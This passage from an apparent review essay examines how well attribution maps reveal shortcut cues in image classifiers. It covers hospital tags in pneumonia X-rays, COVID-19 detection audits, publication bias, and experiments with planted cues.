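Comparing only harmless lesions would be better. Of the 40 harmless lesions with a ruler, the classifier might call 15 (38%) malignant, compared with 4 (5%) of the 80 without one. Even this comparison could mislead, because doctors may be more likely to measure harmless lesions that look worrying, and those lesions may also fool a classifier. The decisive test, which is missing from the usual account, is to remove the ruler from a photograph, or add one to another, and see whether the classifier's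 answer changes.

The story is still plausible, because rulers are an easy cue to learn and a link between rulers and malignancy in the training data would make a network more likely to learn it. But writers who list the rulers among the successes of attribution are crediting a map that nobody has documented.

### Chest X-rays

Zech and colleagues compared pneumonia networks across hospital systems, using X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a group of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and kept the Indiana images for external tests. The figures below are areas under the ROC curve, which measure how well a network ranks X-rays with pneumonia above those without it.

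| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The bottom row contains the main clue. The network trained on both collections scored 0.931 when it ranked their test images together, but only 0.733 and 0.805 when it ranked each hospital's images separately. The network and the X-rays were the same in both cases, so the network must have been gaining something from the difference between the hospitals when the images were combined.

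That difference was large. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of those from the NIH. In the full collections, Mount Sinai supplied 14,515 of the 15,868 X-rays with pneumonia, or 91%, but only 27,881 of the 138,648 without it, or 20%. A rule that ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without looking at anybody's lungs, would therefore have an area under the curve of about

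(1 + 0.91 − 0.20) / 2 ≈ 0.86

Zech and colleagues ran this rule on their test images and got 0.861, so knowing the hospital would be enough to get most of the 0.931 score. They added the calculation after outside reviewers had seen their analysis.

The network trained on both collections still had the highest score in Indiana, so training on more varied data may have helped. The shortcut's clearest effect was to inflate the internal result. The Indiana figures are also uncertain, because only 39 of the 3,807 X-rays there showed pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.815 score is 0.745 to 0.885.

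Zech and colleagues tested the explanation by varying the link between hospital and disease. They assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5% in every group. Only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals differed.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
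| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the networks did about as well on the Indiana data as on the internal test data. As the difference in rates grew, the internal scores rose and the Indiana scores fell. This is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital as a shortcut, and the researchers didn't need an attribution map to get it.

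The famous picture of the metal token comes from another part of the study. After finding that the hospital mattered, Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to recognise it from an X-ray. The network was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 test images from NIH, 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai and 737 of 771 from Indiana. They drew the maps from this network, so the maps show how a network can recognise a hospital, but the pneumonia networks may have done it differently.

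The last layer of the hospital network divides the picture into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. The researchers calculated a score for each of the three hospitals in each of the 49 cells and converted the scores into probabilities. In cell (i, j), the probability of the NIH was

P(NIH) = e^(Y_NIH) / (e^(Y_NIH) + e^(Y_MountSinai) + e^(Y_Indiana))

where each Y is the score for that hospital in that cell. In a sample of 100 NIH X-rays, an average of 35.7 cells gave the NIH a probability of at least 95%. The lowest number for any X-ray was 21, and in at least one X-ray all 49 cells did so. The corners were especially strong, but most of the picture was enough to identify the hospital.

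A map of these probabilities would have been bright nearly everywhere. To bring out the most influential regions, Zech and colleagues took the NIH score in each cell, subtracted the scores for the other two hospitals, and then subtracted the average over all the cells. The resulting maps highlight a metal token, which technicians place on the patient to mark left or right. If the cell with the token had a value of 10 and the other 48 cells had 8, for example, subtracting the average would leave the token at about 2 and everything else near zero. The researchers explain that they needed the extra calculation because so many regions contributed, but readers can easily miss this when they see the picture without its caption.

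The token was thus the part of a distributed cue that people could see and name. Zech and colleagues state that the networks did not need it, and suggest that differences in how hospitals take, process or compress X-rays could also reveal the source. The count of 35.7 cells can't show how evenly these signs were spread across the image, because a cell in the last layer of a deep network can draw on pixels far outside its own square, so some cells may have been responding to the token from a distance. Covering everything except one region at a time would be a better test.

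The published tests also do not show whether the pneumonia networks used the token at all. The experiment with different pneumonia rates confirms that the networks relied on which hospital an X-ray came from, but not which cues they used to identify it. To confirm that the networks used the token, the researchers would have had to remove it from the X-rays and run the networks again.

The same study also shows how easily people overlook a cue that affects a whole image. A network made no errors on 6,254 test images when telling X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department. Zech and colleagues noticed the differences between the two sets only later, when they looked through the images by hand. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, the emergency X-rays carried distinctive text, and the hospital's archive stored them with inverted colours,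 so that air looked white. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so a model could use the scanner as a shortcut even within one hospital.

In the COVID-19 case, the way researchers had collected the data already gave reason to suspect a shortcut. Early in the pandemic, many groups trained networks on X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source and X-rays of other people from another, so any consistent difference between the sources could predict the diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks on such data and investigated them in several ways.

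External tests exposed the problem, since the networks were almost perfect on new images from the same sources but much worse on images from other hospitals. As in the pneumonia case, the drop in accuracy did not show which cues were responsible.

Saliency maps often highlighted parts of the lungs, as they should for a lung disease, but they also highlighted left and right markers, other annotations, and the edges of the image. This narrowed the search for shortcuts considerably, although a highlighted region can be hard to interpret. If a map highlights the edge of an X-ray, for example, the network might be using its brightness, the patient's position, or something else there.

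The researchers eased that difficulty by training generative models to turn an X-ray without COVID-19 into one that looked as if it came from the COVID-19 collection, and the reverse. A viewer can compare the two versions and see what changed, including differences in brightness that have no clear outline on a map. But these models learn how the two collections differ, and a classifier may ignore some of those differences.

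DeGrave and colleagues confirmed that the classifier relied on the markers by manually exchanging them between X-rays and measuring how its output changed. This test doesn't require trusting either the maps or the generated images. It works best for cues that someone can cut out and move. How much each cue contributed to the drop in performance at other hospitals remained uncertain.

The study also gives a reason not to rely on external tests alone. DeGrave and colleagues argue that a shortcut may still work at a new hospital if the same cue is associated with the disease there, so a good external result doesn't prove that a network has learned the medical signs. They therefore recommend requiring explanation methods before clinical use. Their own investigation supports a somewhat different recommendation, to use maps together with tests that can contradict them.

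The table below compares the six cases.

| Case | What raised the suspicion | What the map added | Confirmation test | What stayed unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse source tag | A map, during a comparison of two models | The location of an unsuspected cue | Removing the tag, adding it to a car, comparing tagged and untagged horses | How much of the score depended on the tag |
| Aeroplane padding | A group of similar maps, after manual inspection had missed the cue | The location of the cue, once SpRAy had sorted the maps | Replacing the padding in five ways | How often the padding decided the answer |
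| Snow behind wolves | Nothing, since the researchers planted the cue | Help for students in naming the snow | Predictions on 60 further photographs | The effect of a second look, and the rate of false alarms |
| Rulers | Not documented | No documented map | None documented | How anyone noticed, and whether the classifier relied on rulers |
| Metal token | External tests and unequal pneumonia rates | A nameable part of a distributed cue, in a separate network | Varying the pneumonia rates, which tested the hospital but not the token | Whether the pneumonia networks used the token |
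| COVID-19 X-rays | Separate sources for the two classes, and external tests | Candidate cues outside the lungs | Exchanging markers between X-rays | How much each cue contributed to the drop at other hospitals |

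## Audits that found nothing

Reassuring attribution maps are common in published papers. A paper on a new diagnostic network, for example, may print its accuracy figures next to a few heatmaps that highlight the lungs or a tumour. In that sense, audits that found nothing do get published, but deliberate audits are harder to find. In these, researchers decide which shortcuts to look for, explain how they chose the images, and have some idea of how likely they were to notice a shortcut if the model had one.

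### Maps printed beside an accuracy figure

In *Artificial intelligence for the detection of COVID-19 pneumonia on chest CT*, Harmon, Sanford and colleagues (2020) trained networks on scans from several countries. The best network classified 90.8% of 1,337 test patients correctly. The researchers published Grad-CAM maps for five patients they call representative, all of whom had COVID-19 and had been correctly diagnosed by the network. They read the maps as showing consistent activity in the outer parts of the lungs affected by the disease.

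The researchers did not test the maps by removing a cue, but they did crop the scans to the lungs so that the network could not use objects outside the body, such as the isolation bags around patients in Hubei. They also retrained the network without the patients from Tokyo, and it still detected 87 of the 109 COVID-19 cases there. But that test included no uninfected people from Tokyo, and the researchers acknowledge that their positive and negative cases came from separate populations. Nothing suggests that this network used a shortcut, but five hand-picked maps would be a poor way to find one.

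Hashmi, Katiyar and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Pneumonia Detection in Chest Xray Images Using Deep Transfer Learning*, combined five networks to detect pneumonia in X-rays from a women's and children's hospital in Guangzhou. The combined model classified 98.43% of 700 test images correctly. They printed maps from the five separate networks, with examples of bacterial and viral pneumonia. They didn't say how many maps they inspected or how they chose the examples, and they ran no confirmation test. They concluded that the networks could identify the affected regions, but wrote that explaining the predictions needed further work.

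Neither group said in advance what a bad map would look like. Hashmi and colleagues counted as correct a highlight on the abnormal lung for bacterial pneumonia and a diffuse pattern across both lungs for viral pneumonia. In one advanced case, Harmon and colleagues saw activity outside the most solid patches of diseased lung and took it as a sign that the network had learned features other than those of ordinary pneumonia. Each reading is medically reasonable, but together they leave few patterns inside the chest that would count against a network.

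A highlight on normal anatomy can be a sign of a shortcut. Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, retrained ten published designs on X-rays from British hospitals. Staff usually take chest X-rays from back to front, but take them from front to back if the patient is too ill to get into position. In the training data, 83% of the COVID-19 X-rays were front-to-back views, compared with 65% of the others. Maps from the best network consistently highlighted the edges of the heart, which look different in the two views. The network also produced more false positives on front-to-back images.

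The researchers suggest that the network may have used the view as a shortcut. A reader who didn't know about the imbalance would probably see a highlighted heart and not suspect a problem. The shortcut is unconfirmed, because front-to-back X-rays come from sicker patients, who may be harder to diagnose anyway. Cropping to the lungs did not eliminate shortcuts in this study either. Tubes, wires and bone were still visible, and the cropped version of the best network made more errors on patients with other kinds of pneumonia (51%, up from 40%).

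The number of maps also limits what an audit can find. Suppose that a cue affects a share p of the images, and that a reader who sees the map of an affected image notices the cue with probability d. If the auditor picks n images at random, the chance of noticing the cue at least once is

1 − (1 − pd)^n

The table gives this chance for audits of different sizes.

| Share of maps that would reveal the cue (pd) | 5 maps | 20 maps | 100 maps | 500 maps |
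|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% | over 99% |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% | 99% |

About a fifth of the horse photographs carried a tag. Even if a reader would notice the tag on every picture that had one, a reader who checked five random maps would still miss it about a third of the time. The chance of finding a cue is lower when researchers choose maps for their clarity. It is also lower for a distributed cue, such as a scanner's brightness. The calculation assumes that each map gives a new, independent chance to notice the cue, but someone who doesn't recognise brightness as a cue in the first map is unlikely to recognise it in the five-hundredth.

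Some researchers inspect maps on a larger scale and with clearer criteria. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists reviewed 912 images with their Grad-CAM maps and judged whether each map marked the tumour, missed a worrying region or highlighted something irrelevant. The researchers also compared the maps with radiologists' outlines of the tumours. The overlap (shared area divided by combined area) averaged 0.72. Because a map can fail such a check, a good result is more informative than a few attractive pictures. But the check only concerns location, and a network can respond to an irrelevant property of the image in the same place as the tumour.

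### The COVID-Net audit

In *COVID-Net*, Wang, Lin and Wong (2020) audited their own network early in the pandemic. It sorted chest X-rays into normal, COVID-19 and other infections with 93.3% accuracy. They wanted to make sure that it wasn't reaching the right answers by relying on features outside the body, symbols embedded in the image, or imaging artifacts. They used GSInquire, an attribution method that Lin had helped to develop, which marks the regions it identifies as critical to a decision. In several X-rays of COVID-19 patients, these regions were mainly in the lungs. They considered this validation that the network was not relying on improper information.

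That conclusion was much stronger than the evidence. The researchers don't say how many images they inspected or how they chose the ones they printed, and they report no confirmation test. All the normal X-rays in their dataset, COVIDx, came from one of its five source collections, and that collection supplied no COVID-19 cases. A network could learn to recognise that collection, and the signs of this might appear mainly on normal X-rays, but the printed examples are all COVID-19 cases. Highlights on the lungs also don't rule out an imaging artifact, because an artifact can cover the lungs.

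The same team audited later networks with GSInquire. *COVID-Net CXR-2* (2021) describes an audit meant to ensure that the network used clinically relevant signs rather than artifacts or embedded metadata. For *COVID-Net CT-2* (2021), two radiologists reviewed the results for selected patients. They added medical expertise, but could judge only what the selected maps showed.

In *Was there COVID-19 back in 2012?*, Banerjee, Sinha and colleagues (2020) ran the original COVID-Net, with its published weights, on three large collections of X-rays taken before the disease existed, so every COVID-19 diagnosis was a false positive. Two of the collections also record which patients had support devices, such as breathing tubes.

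| Collection | X-rays that COVID-Net labelled COVID-19 | Same figure for X-rays with support devices |
|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 55.3% | 52.7% |
| MIMIC-CXR | 23.4% | 21.2% |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.5% | Not recorded |

On newer X-rays from Emory University's hospitals, the network flagged about 61% of images from patients with COVID-19 and about 61% from patients without it, so its answer carried almost no information. Some infected patients have normal X-rays, which would explain missed cases but not the false positives.

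Banerjee and colleagues suggest that the false-positive rate was very low on ChestX-ray14 because this collection has fewer cases of lung opacity, a cloudy appearance that is easy to mistake for COVID-19. But ChestX-ray14 was also the original source of the normal X-rays in COVIDx and of most of those with other infections, so COVID-Net may have learned to treat the look of this collection as a sign that a patient did not have COVID-19. Memorized images can't explain the low rate, because COVIDx contained fewer than 14,000 X-rays without COVID-19, while ChestX-ray14 has about 112,000. On MIMIC-CXR, most of the false positives were X-rays with no chest disease, which lung opacity can't easily explain. These results fit a source shortcut but don't prove one.

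Banerjee and colleagues showed a random sample of Grad-CAM maps to two radiologists and concluded that COVID-Net focused mainly on support devices. Their own figures offer little evidence for this. In both collections with device records, COVID-Net labelled X-rays with devices as COVID-19 slightly less often than X-rays in general. Patients with devices differ from other patients in many ways, so the comparison can't rule out some reliance on the devices, but the maps may well have suggested a shortcut that the network wasn't using. Erasing the devices from some of the images and running the network again would have been a better test.

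In an earlier study of models trained on COVIDx, *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021), Harkness, Hall and colleagues retrained COVID-Net and two other published designs on a balanced version of the dataset. They then tested the models on X-rays from other public collections and from a hospital trust in Leeds.

| Design | Accuracy on COVIDx | Accuracy on other public collections | Accuracy in Leeds |
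|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-Net | 86% | 38% | 44% |
| DarkCovidNet | 88% | 43% | 45% |
| CoroNet | 88% | 35% | 22% |

Random guessing among three classes would score about 33%. Scores dropped partly because the new tests were harder, with stricter definitions of pneumonia and a wider range of patients without it. Of the 4,305 "pneumonia" X-rays that COVIDx took from its largest source, only 264 had originally carried that label, and COVIDx's normal class left out people with other lung conditions. The researchers argue that the drop was still too steep for ordinary differences between hospitals to explain.

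Inspecting the data revealed several cues that a network could have used. One collection had disc-shaped markers on its COVID-19 X-rays, nearly all the children's X-rays were in the class for other pneumonias, and image resolution varied with the source. Clinicians also reviewed 500 Grad-CAM maps, many of which highlighted bones and soft tissue rather than the hazy lung patches typical of COVID-19.

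This contradicts Wang and colleagues' impression from their few examples, but the two audits differ in too many ways for the reason to be clear. The audits used different attribution methods and separately trained networks, and Harkness and colleagues (2021) don't say which of the three designs produced the 500 maps, though the one they printed came from DarkCovidNet.

COVID-Net therefore comes close to being a case where later work overturned a clean audit. Its audit did not reveal that the network would fail badly on X-rays from elsewhere, and the data contained several shortcuts that could have contributed to the failure. But none of these later studies removed a suspected cue from an X-ray and reran the original network. DeGrave and colleagues swapped markers between X-rays, but they tested networks they had trained themselves.

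### How often researchers check their maps

Attribution maps are common in research on brain tumor MRI and oral cancer photographs, but their use varies between the two fields, and most studies in both do without them. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found an explanation method in 40 of 213 studies (19%). *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* found one in 47 of 127 studies (37%), including 31 that used Grad-CAM.

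In *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues (2026) reviewed 371 studies from 2017 to 2024 that made explanation a focus. They found that 178 (48%) reported no validation of the explanations. Validation was more common for mammography and ultrasound (over 70% of studies) than for CT and MRI (under 50%).

The other 193 studies did not necessarily show that their maps were accurate. In 104 of them, the main check was asking doctors or other users whether the explanations made sense. Users can spot an obviously irrelevant highlight, but a map that makes sense to a radiologist may still misrepresent how the network reached its prediction. Only 10 studies relied on quantitative metrics, and Fotopoulos and colleagues note that these metrics mostly measured the quality of the predictions rather than the explanations.

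Human testing appears to be even rarer in explainable AI research as a whole. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched 18,254 papers and found 128 (0.7%) with a human study. This figure isn't comparable with the one for cancer imaging, because many of those papers aren't about medicine, and a study of whether people understand an explanation doesn't necessarily test whether the explanation is true.

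All such counts depend on what reviewers accept as an explanation. *Deep learning in rib fracture imaging* scored 25 studies on a ten-item checklist and rated 36% of them as handling explainability properly. Explainability was the only item on which the raters agreed poorly, with agreement of 0.19 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement on several other items was above 0.8.

### Is there a file drawer?

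Many researchers believe that medical AI has a publication bias, but measurements of it are less common. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* describes several forms it can take, including reporting only a study's favourable outcomes and wording negative results to sound positive. *Artificial intelligence in neurovascular surgery* reports only a handful of openly negative studies and warns that its own conclusions may be too optimistic as a result. A shortage of negative papers suggests publication bias, but it would also arise if most of the systems worked.

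One analysis that tested for the bias found little of it. *Effectiveness of screening modalities for early detection of diabetic retinopathy* used funnel plots, which show each study's result against its precision. If small studies with poor results have gone unpublished, one side of the plot has a gap. The plots for AI tools were symmetrical, and Egger's test, a statistical check for the same gap, was not significant. Such tests can miss a bias when there are few studies, but the result is a reason not to assume that many poor results go unpublished in every part of medical AI.

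These reviews concern the accuracy of diagnostic tools and do not measure how many attribution audits go unpublished, so they cannot be used to estimate how many clean audits are missing. Funnel plots would not help much, because an audit that concludes "the maps look fine" has no effect size or margin of error to plot. An estimate would require a count of the audits researchers had started, perhaps from a register or a survey, to compare with the number published.

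### Remedies

Registered reports would address the cause of the problem, because a journal reviews the question and methods before the researchers have any results and agrees to publish whatever they find. *Artificial intelligence in neurovascular surgery* supports them, along with compulsory publication of all registered AI trials. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, a review of 14 studies, recommends that researchers specify in advance what they expect an explanation to show and report failures openly. These are proposals, and neither review is evidence that they work for attribution audits.

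Before looking at any maps, an auditor could list the suspected shortcuts, draw images at random from every class, define what counts as a suspicious map, and choose a confirmation test. It would also help to include some models with planted shortcuts, without telling the people reading the maps which ones. If the audit found no other shortcuts, the results on the planted models would provide an estimate of its sensitivity, at least to cues like the planted ones.

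Sharing models and code has already let other researchers scrutinize published work. Wang and colleagues released COVID-Net openly, so Banerjee and colleagues could run the original network on hundreds of thousands of other X-rays within months. Harkness and colleagues chose the designs for their 2021 study partly because the code was available. Researchers can't scrutinize most clean results this way. Only 65 of the 371 cancer imaging studies that Fotopoulos and colleagues reviewed had shared any code. The share rose only slightly, from 16% for studies published up to 2023 to 19% for those published in 2024.

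## Experiments with planted shortcuts

Researchers who plant a shortcut know which models have it, so they can report how often an explanation method misses it as well as how often it finds it. They add a cue to one class of training images, train a network, confirm that it relies on the cue, and test whether the method reveals the cue. Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, call such experiments "counterauditing". Researchers still choose which cues to plant and which experiments to publish.

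In these experiments, attribution maps often show a small, visible cue to a reader who already suspects it, provided the cue is in the image. They work much less well when the cue is blur or when the reader doesn't suspect a shortcut.

### Tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

Adebayo and colleagues planted three cues: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. They used hand X-rays sorted into five stages of bone age, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added each cue to images from only one class. In the bone-age data, for example, the tag appeared on X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

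A network may ignore a planted cue. To check, the researchers took images without the cue that the network had put in some other class, added the cue, and counted how many moved into the cue's class:

spurious score = P(prediction with the cue = the cue's class | prediction without the cue = another class)

If 90 of 100 such X-rays changed to "pre-puberty" when the researchers added the tag, the score would be 0.90. The researchers counted a network as faulty if it scored above 0.85 for one of the cues, and as sound if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and every class. These thresholds leave little doubt about the correct answer to each audit, but they exclude networks that rely partly on a cue, such as one that changes its prediction for half of the X-rays when the tag is added.

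The attribution methods were gradients, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image) and Guided Backprop (which discards negative signals while it computes the gradient). Three measures compare pairs of maps:

- Known-signal detection compares a faulty network's map of an image that has the cue with an ideal map in which only the cue is bright. A high score is good.
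- Cause for concern compares the maps that a faulty and a sound network produce for an image without the cue. A high score is bad, because the faulty network then gives the auditor nothing unusual to see.
- False alarm compares the maps of a faulty and a sound network for an image with the cue. A high score is bad here too, because an auditor may blame the sound network as well. A variant compares the sound network's map with the ideal map.

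The scores use the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical pictures. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and anything above 0.75 as high. The table gives the bone-age results.

| Cue and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag: known-signal detection | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
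| Tag: cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag: false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag: sound network against the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur: known-signal detection | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur: cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur: false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

A known-signal score of 0.65 can't be converted into a sensitivity, meaning how often an auditor would find the tag, because nobody knows how similar a map has to be to the ideal one before a person notices the cue. The scores are more useful for comparisons. Every method scored at least three times as high for the tag as for the blur, which suggests that the methods locate a tag much better than a blurred background. However, an appendix table gives scores of 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison on the bone-age blur networks, and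 the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

The false-alarm results are more damaging to attribution. With gradients, the faulty network's map scored 0.65 against the ideal map, but the sound network's map still scored 0.56. On the dog photographs, the sound network scored higher than the faulty one, 0.76 to 0.71. A bright tag on one of these maps would give an auditor little reason to conclude that the network relied on it, since the tag may simply stand out in the picture.

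### When the images lack the cue

Adebayo and colleagues use the cause-for-concern measure to represent an auditor who does not know about the cue and sees only images without it. But an auditor can be unaware of a cue that is in the images, as with the horse tag. If auditors draw images from the collection that supplied the training data, those images will usually include the cue. The measure better represents a hospital that buys a network and audits it on its own X-rays, which don't contain the cue.

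Even for that hospital, the scores are hard to interpret. The researchers concluded that the maps would not alert an auditor to the tag. But for three of the four methods, the similarity between the faulty and sound networks' maps was only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by the researchers' own guide, so the maps looked rather different. The study lacks a baseline for how much maps differ between sound networks. Two sound networks that start training from different random weights also produce different maps, and if their similarity is also around 0.37, an auditor couldn't use the difference to identify the faulty network.

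An attribution map can reveal a cue even on images that lack it, at least when the cue always appears in the same place. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a network that learned to recognise automobiles by a white square of 5 by 5 pixels in the top left corner. It correctly classified 98.0% of test images with the square but only 63.0% of those without it. On images with the square, the brightest point of the map fell inside it 96% of the time for a simple saliency map and 100% of the time for Grad-CAM. On images without it, the brightest point still fell in that area 56% of the time for the saliency map and 92% for Grad-CAM, which might well alert an auditor who did not know about the square. The brightest point never fell there for a network trained without the square.

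*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) reports the opposite for a planted patch. The Grad-CAM map of a misclassified image without the patch did not point to the patch as the cause, and the paper argues that auditors have to trace such errors back to the training images. The example uses only one image, so it doesn't refute the textbook's result, but it shows that Grad-CAM can't be relied on to reveal a cue that is absent from the image.

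Denain and Steinhardt supplied the baseline that the cause-for-concern measure lacks. They trained 12 normal networks that differed only in their random starting points and compared each faulty network's maps with theirs:

anomaly score = (average distance from the faulty network's map to the normal maps) / (average distance between the normal maps)

They averaged this score over 50 ordinary test images and counted a network as detected if its average was higher than every normal network's. The faults included a printed class number in the corner of some training images, a backdoor (a pixel pattern that makes the network misclassify an image), blurred faces throughout the training data, and a class with no training images.

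| Method | Printed number | Backdoor | Blurred faces | Missing class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 4 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 3 |
| Guided Backprop | 2 of 4 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 3 |
| Grad-CAM | 1 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 3 |

These figures are sensitivities, which similarity scores are not, but they come from very few networks. Another normal network would have roughly a 1 in 13 chance of scoring highest, so Grad-CAM's single success with the printed number could easily be luck, while four out of four for integrated gradients could not. The criterion also favors the methods, because a program made the comparison and had 12 sound networks to compare with, whereas an auditor usually has one network of unknown quality.

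In the same experiment, the results depended heavily on whether the images contained the cue. Integrated gradients exposed only one of the six backdoored networks from ordinary images. When the researchers instead used its maps to rank images with the backdoor pattern above images without it, it scored between 94% and 99%, where 50% is chance. Grad-CAM did equally well with the backdoors but scored only 53% to 55% with the printed number.

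### Differences that a program can read

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue that the measures of Adebayo and colleagues hardly distinguish a perfect explanation from a useless one. They tested this with invented maps for a network that relied on a stripe. On the known-signal detection measure, ideal maps scored 1.000 and maps of pure noise scored 0.965. On the cause-for-concern measure, the ideal maps scored 0.991 and the noise maps 0.996.

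The researchers propose the Explainer Divergence Score, which measures how well a classifier can tell faulty networks from sound ones by their maps. For each cue, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks. They trained the classifier on maps from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on maps from the other 60. The score is the classifier's accuracy on this test, so 50% means that the maps did not help it tell the networks apart.

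The idea comes from information theory. If the classifier is as good as possible, then

loss ≈ 1 − D

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, in bits, between the maps of faulty and sound networks. D is 0 when the two sets of maps have the same distribution and 1 when they never overlap. In practice the classifiers were seldom good enough for this approximation to hold, which is why the researchers report accuracy.

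The experiments used two collections of simple computer-generated shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes, and three cues: a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, and faint random noise over the whole image. The results below are for integrated gradients. The columns headed "unrelated" are for images without a cue, from a class that never had one in training.

| Cue | dSprites, all images | dSprites, unrelated | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, unrelated |
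|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 79.9% | 59.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Stripe | 83.1% | 68.9% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Noise | 71.7% | 61.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |

All of these figures are above chance, including those for noise, a truly distributed cue. So the maps contained information about the shortcut even for images without the cue. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that attribution maps may help detect unknown shortcuts after all, though they concede that people often can't see the relevant differences.

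That conclusion goes too far, because the shortcut was not unknown when the classifier had been trained on 70 networks with exactly the same cue. An auditor copying the method would first have to train dozens of networks with the suspected shortcut, and by then a confirmation test would be simpler. A fairer test would train the classifier on squares and stripes and then evaluate it on noise.

The classifier may have used a shortcut of its own to score perfectly on unrelated 3dshapes images. The faulty and sound networks were trained on different data, which may have left traces in their maps that have little to do with reliance on the square, and the classifier could be detecting those traces. The score is therefore an upper limit on what a person might learn from the maps, and people may learn far less.

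### Which cues the maps pick out

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) forced a network to use a planted cue. They took photographs of two similar bird species and kept each label with probability r, flipping it otherwise. A network that uses only the birds then has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r). With r = 0.5, the labels are random and the limit is 50%. They then altered every image with a positive label, so a network that got 95% right had to be using the alteration.

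Researchers planted a watermark, blur, a brightness change, a hue shift, or pixel noise, each in part of the image. Of 100 networks, 70 reached 95% accuracy. For these networks, nearly all the attribution should have fallen inside the region that the alteration could affect. SHAP did best, but when that region covered 40% of the image, it put only 69% of the attribution there on average. Random attribution would have put 40% there, so SHAP got about halfway from chance to the ideal.

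SHAP's score rose steadily as the watermark became larger. For the other combinations of method and cue, Zhou and colleagues found no consistent relation between the alteration's visibility and the attribution it received. This is better than if attribution had fallen steadily as alterations became fainter, but no method was reliable on faint alterations, which people most need help finding.

The maps were also better at showing the presence of a watermark than its absence. If a network labels an image negative because the watermark is missing, the map should highlight the empty place where the watermark would be. A method like LIME works by covering parts of the image, so it can easily hide a watermark but has no way to add a missing one.

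The alterations covered only part of each image because a measure based on location can't distinguish good maps from bad ones when a cue covers the whole image. Every possible map would then put 100% of its attribution in the right region. Comparison with the ideal maps that Adebayo and colleagues used has the same limitation. Their blur left the foreground sharp. The poor results for blur and brightness thus come from cues with at least some boundary that a map could have shown. It isn't clear what a correct attribution map would look like for a scanner's processing of the whole X-ray.

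In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) planted three cues in X-rays of patients with an enlarged heart: a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines like those from dirt in the X-ray equipment, and a slanted dark area across the bottom. Each cue appeared in 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive training images. They measured how many of the cue's pixels were among the 10% with the highest attribution, using only images where adding or removing the cue changed the model's diagnosis.

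SHAP worked very well on the tag but poorly on the bright lines. It scores patches of an image, and one patch could cover the whole tag, whereas the lines ran through many. Guided Backprop scored about the same whether or not the network relied on the cue, which is consistent with its high false-alarm scores in the bone-age experiment. Attri-Net, a network that builds a map for each disease and bases its diagnosis on them, had the most balanced results. It was the only method to show the bright lines in a way people could interpret.

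Attri-Net has to replace the original network, so it can't audit one that a hospital already uses. But it gives an unusually direct view of a shortcut. *Attri-Net* (2024) describes a later experiment that trained a network on X-rays with a planted tag. The text "CXR-ROOM1" was legible in the network's summary picture of an enlarged heart.

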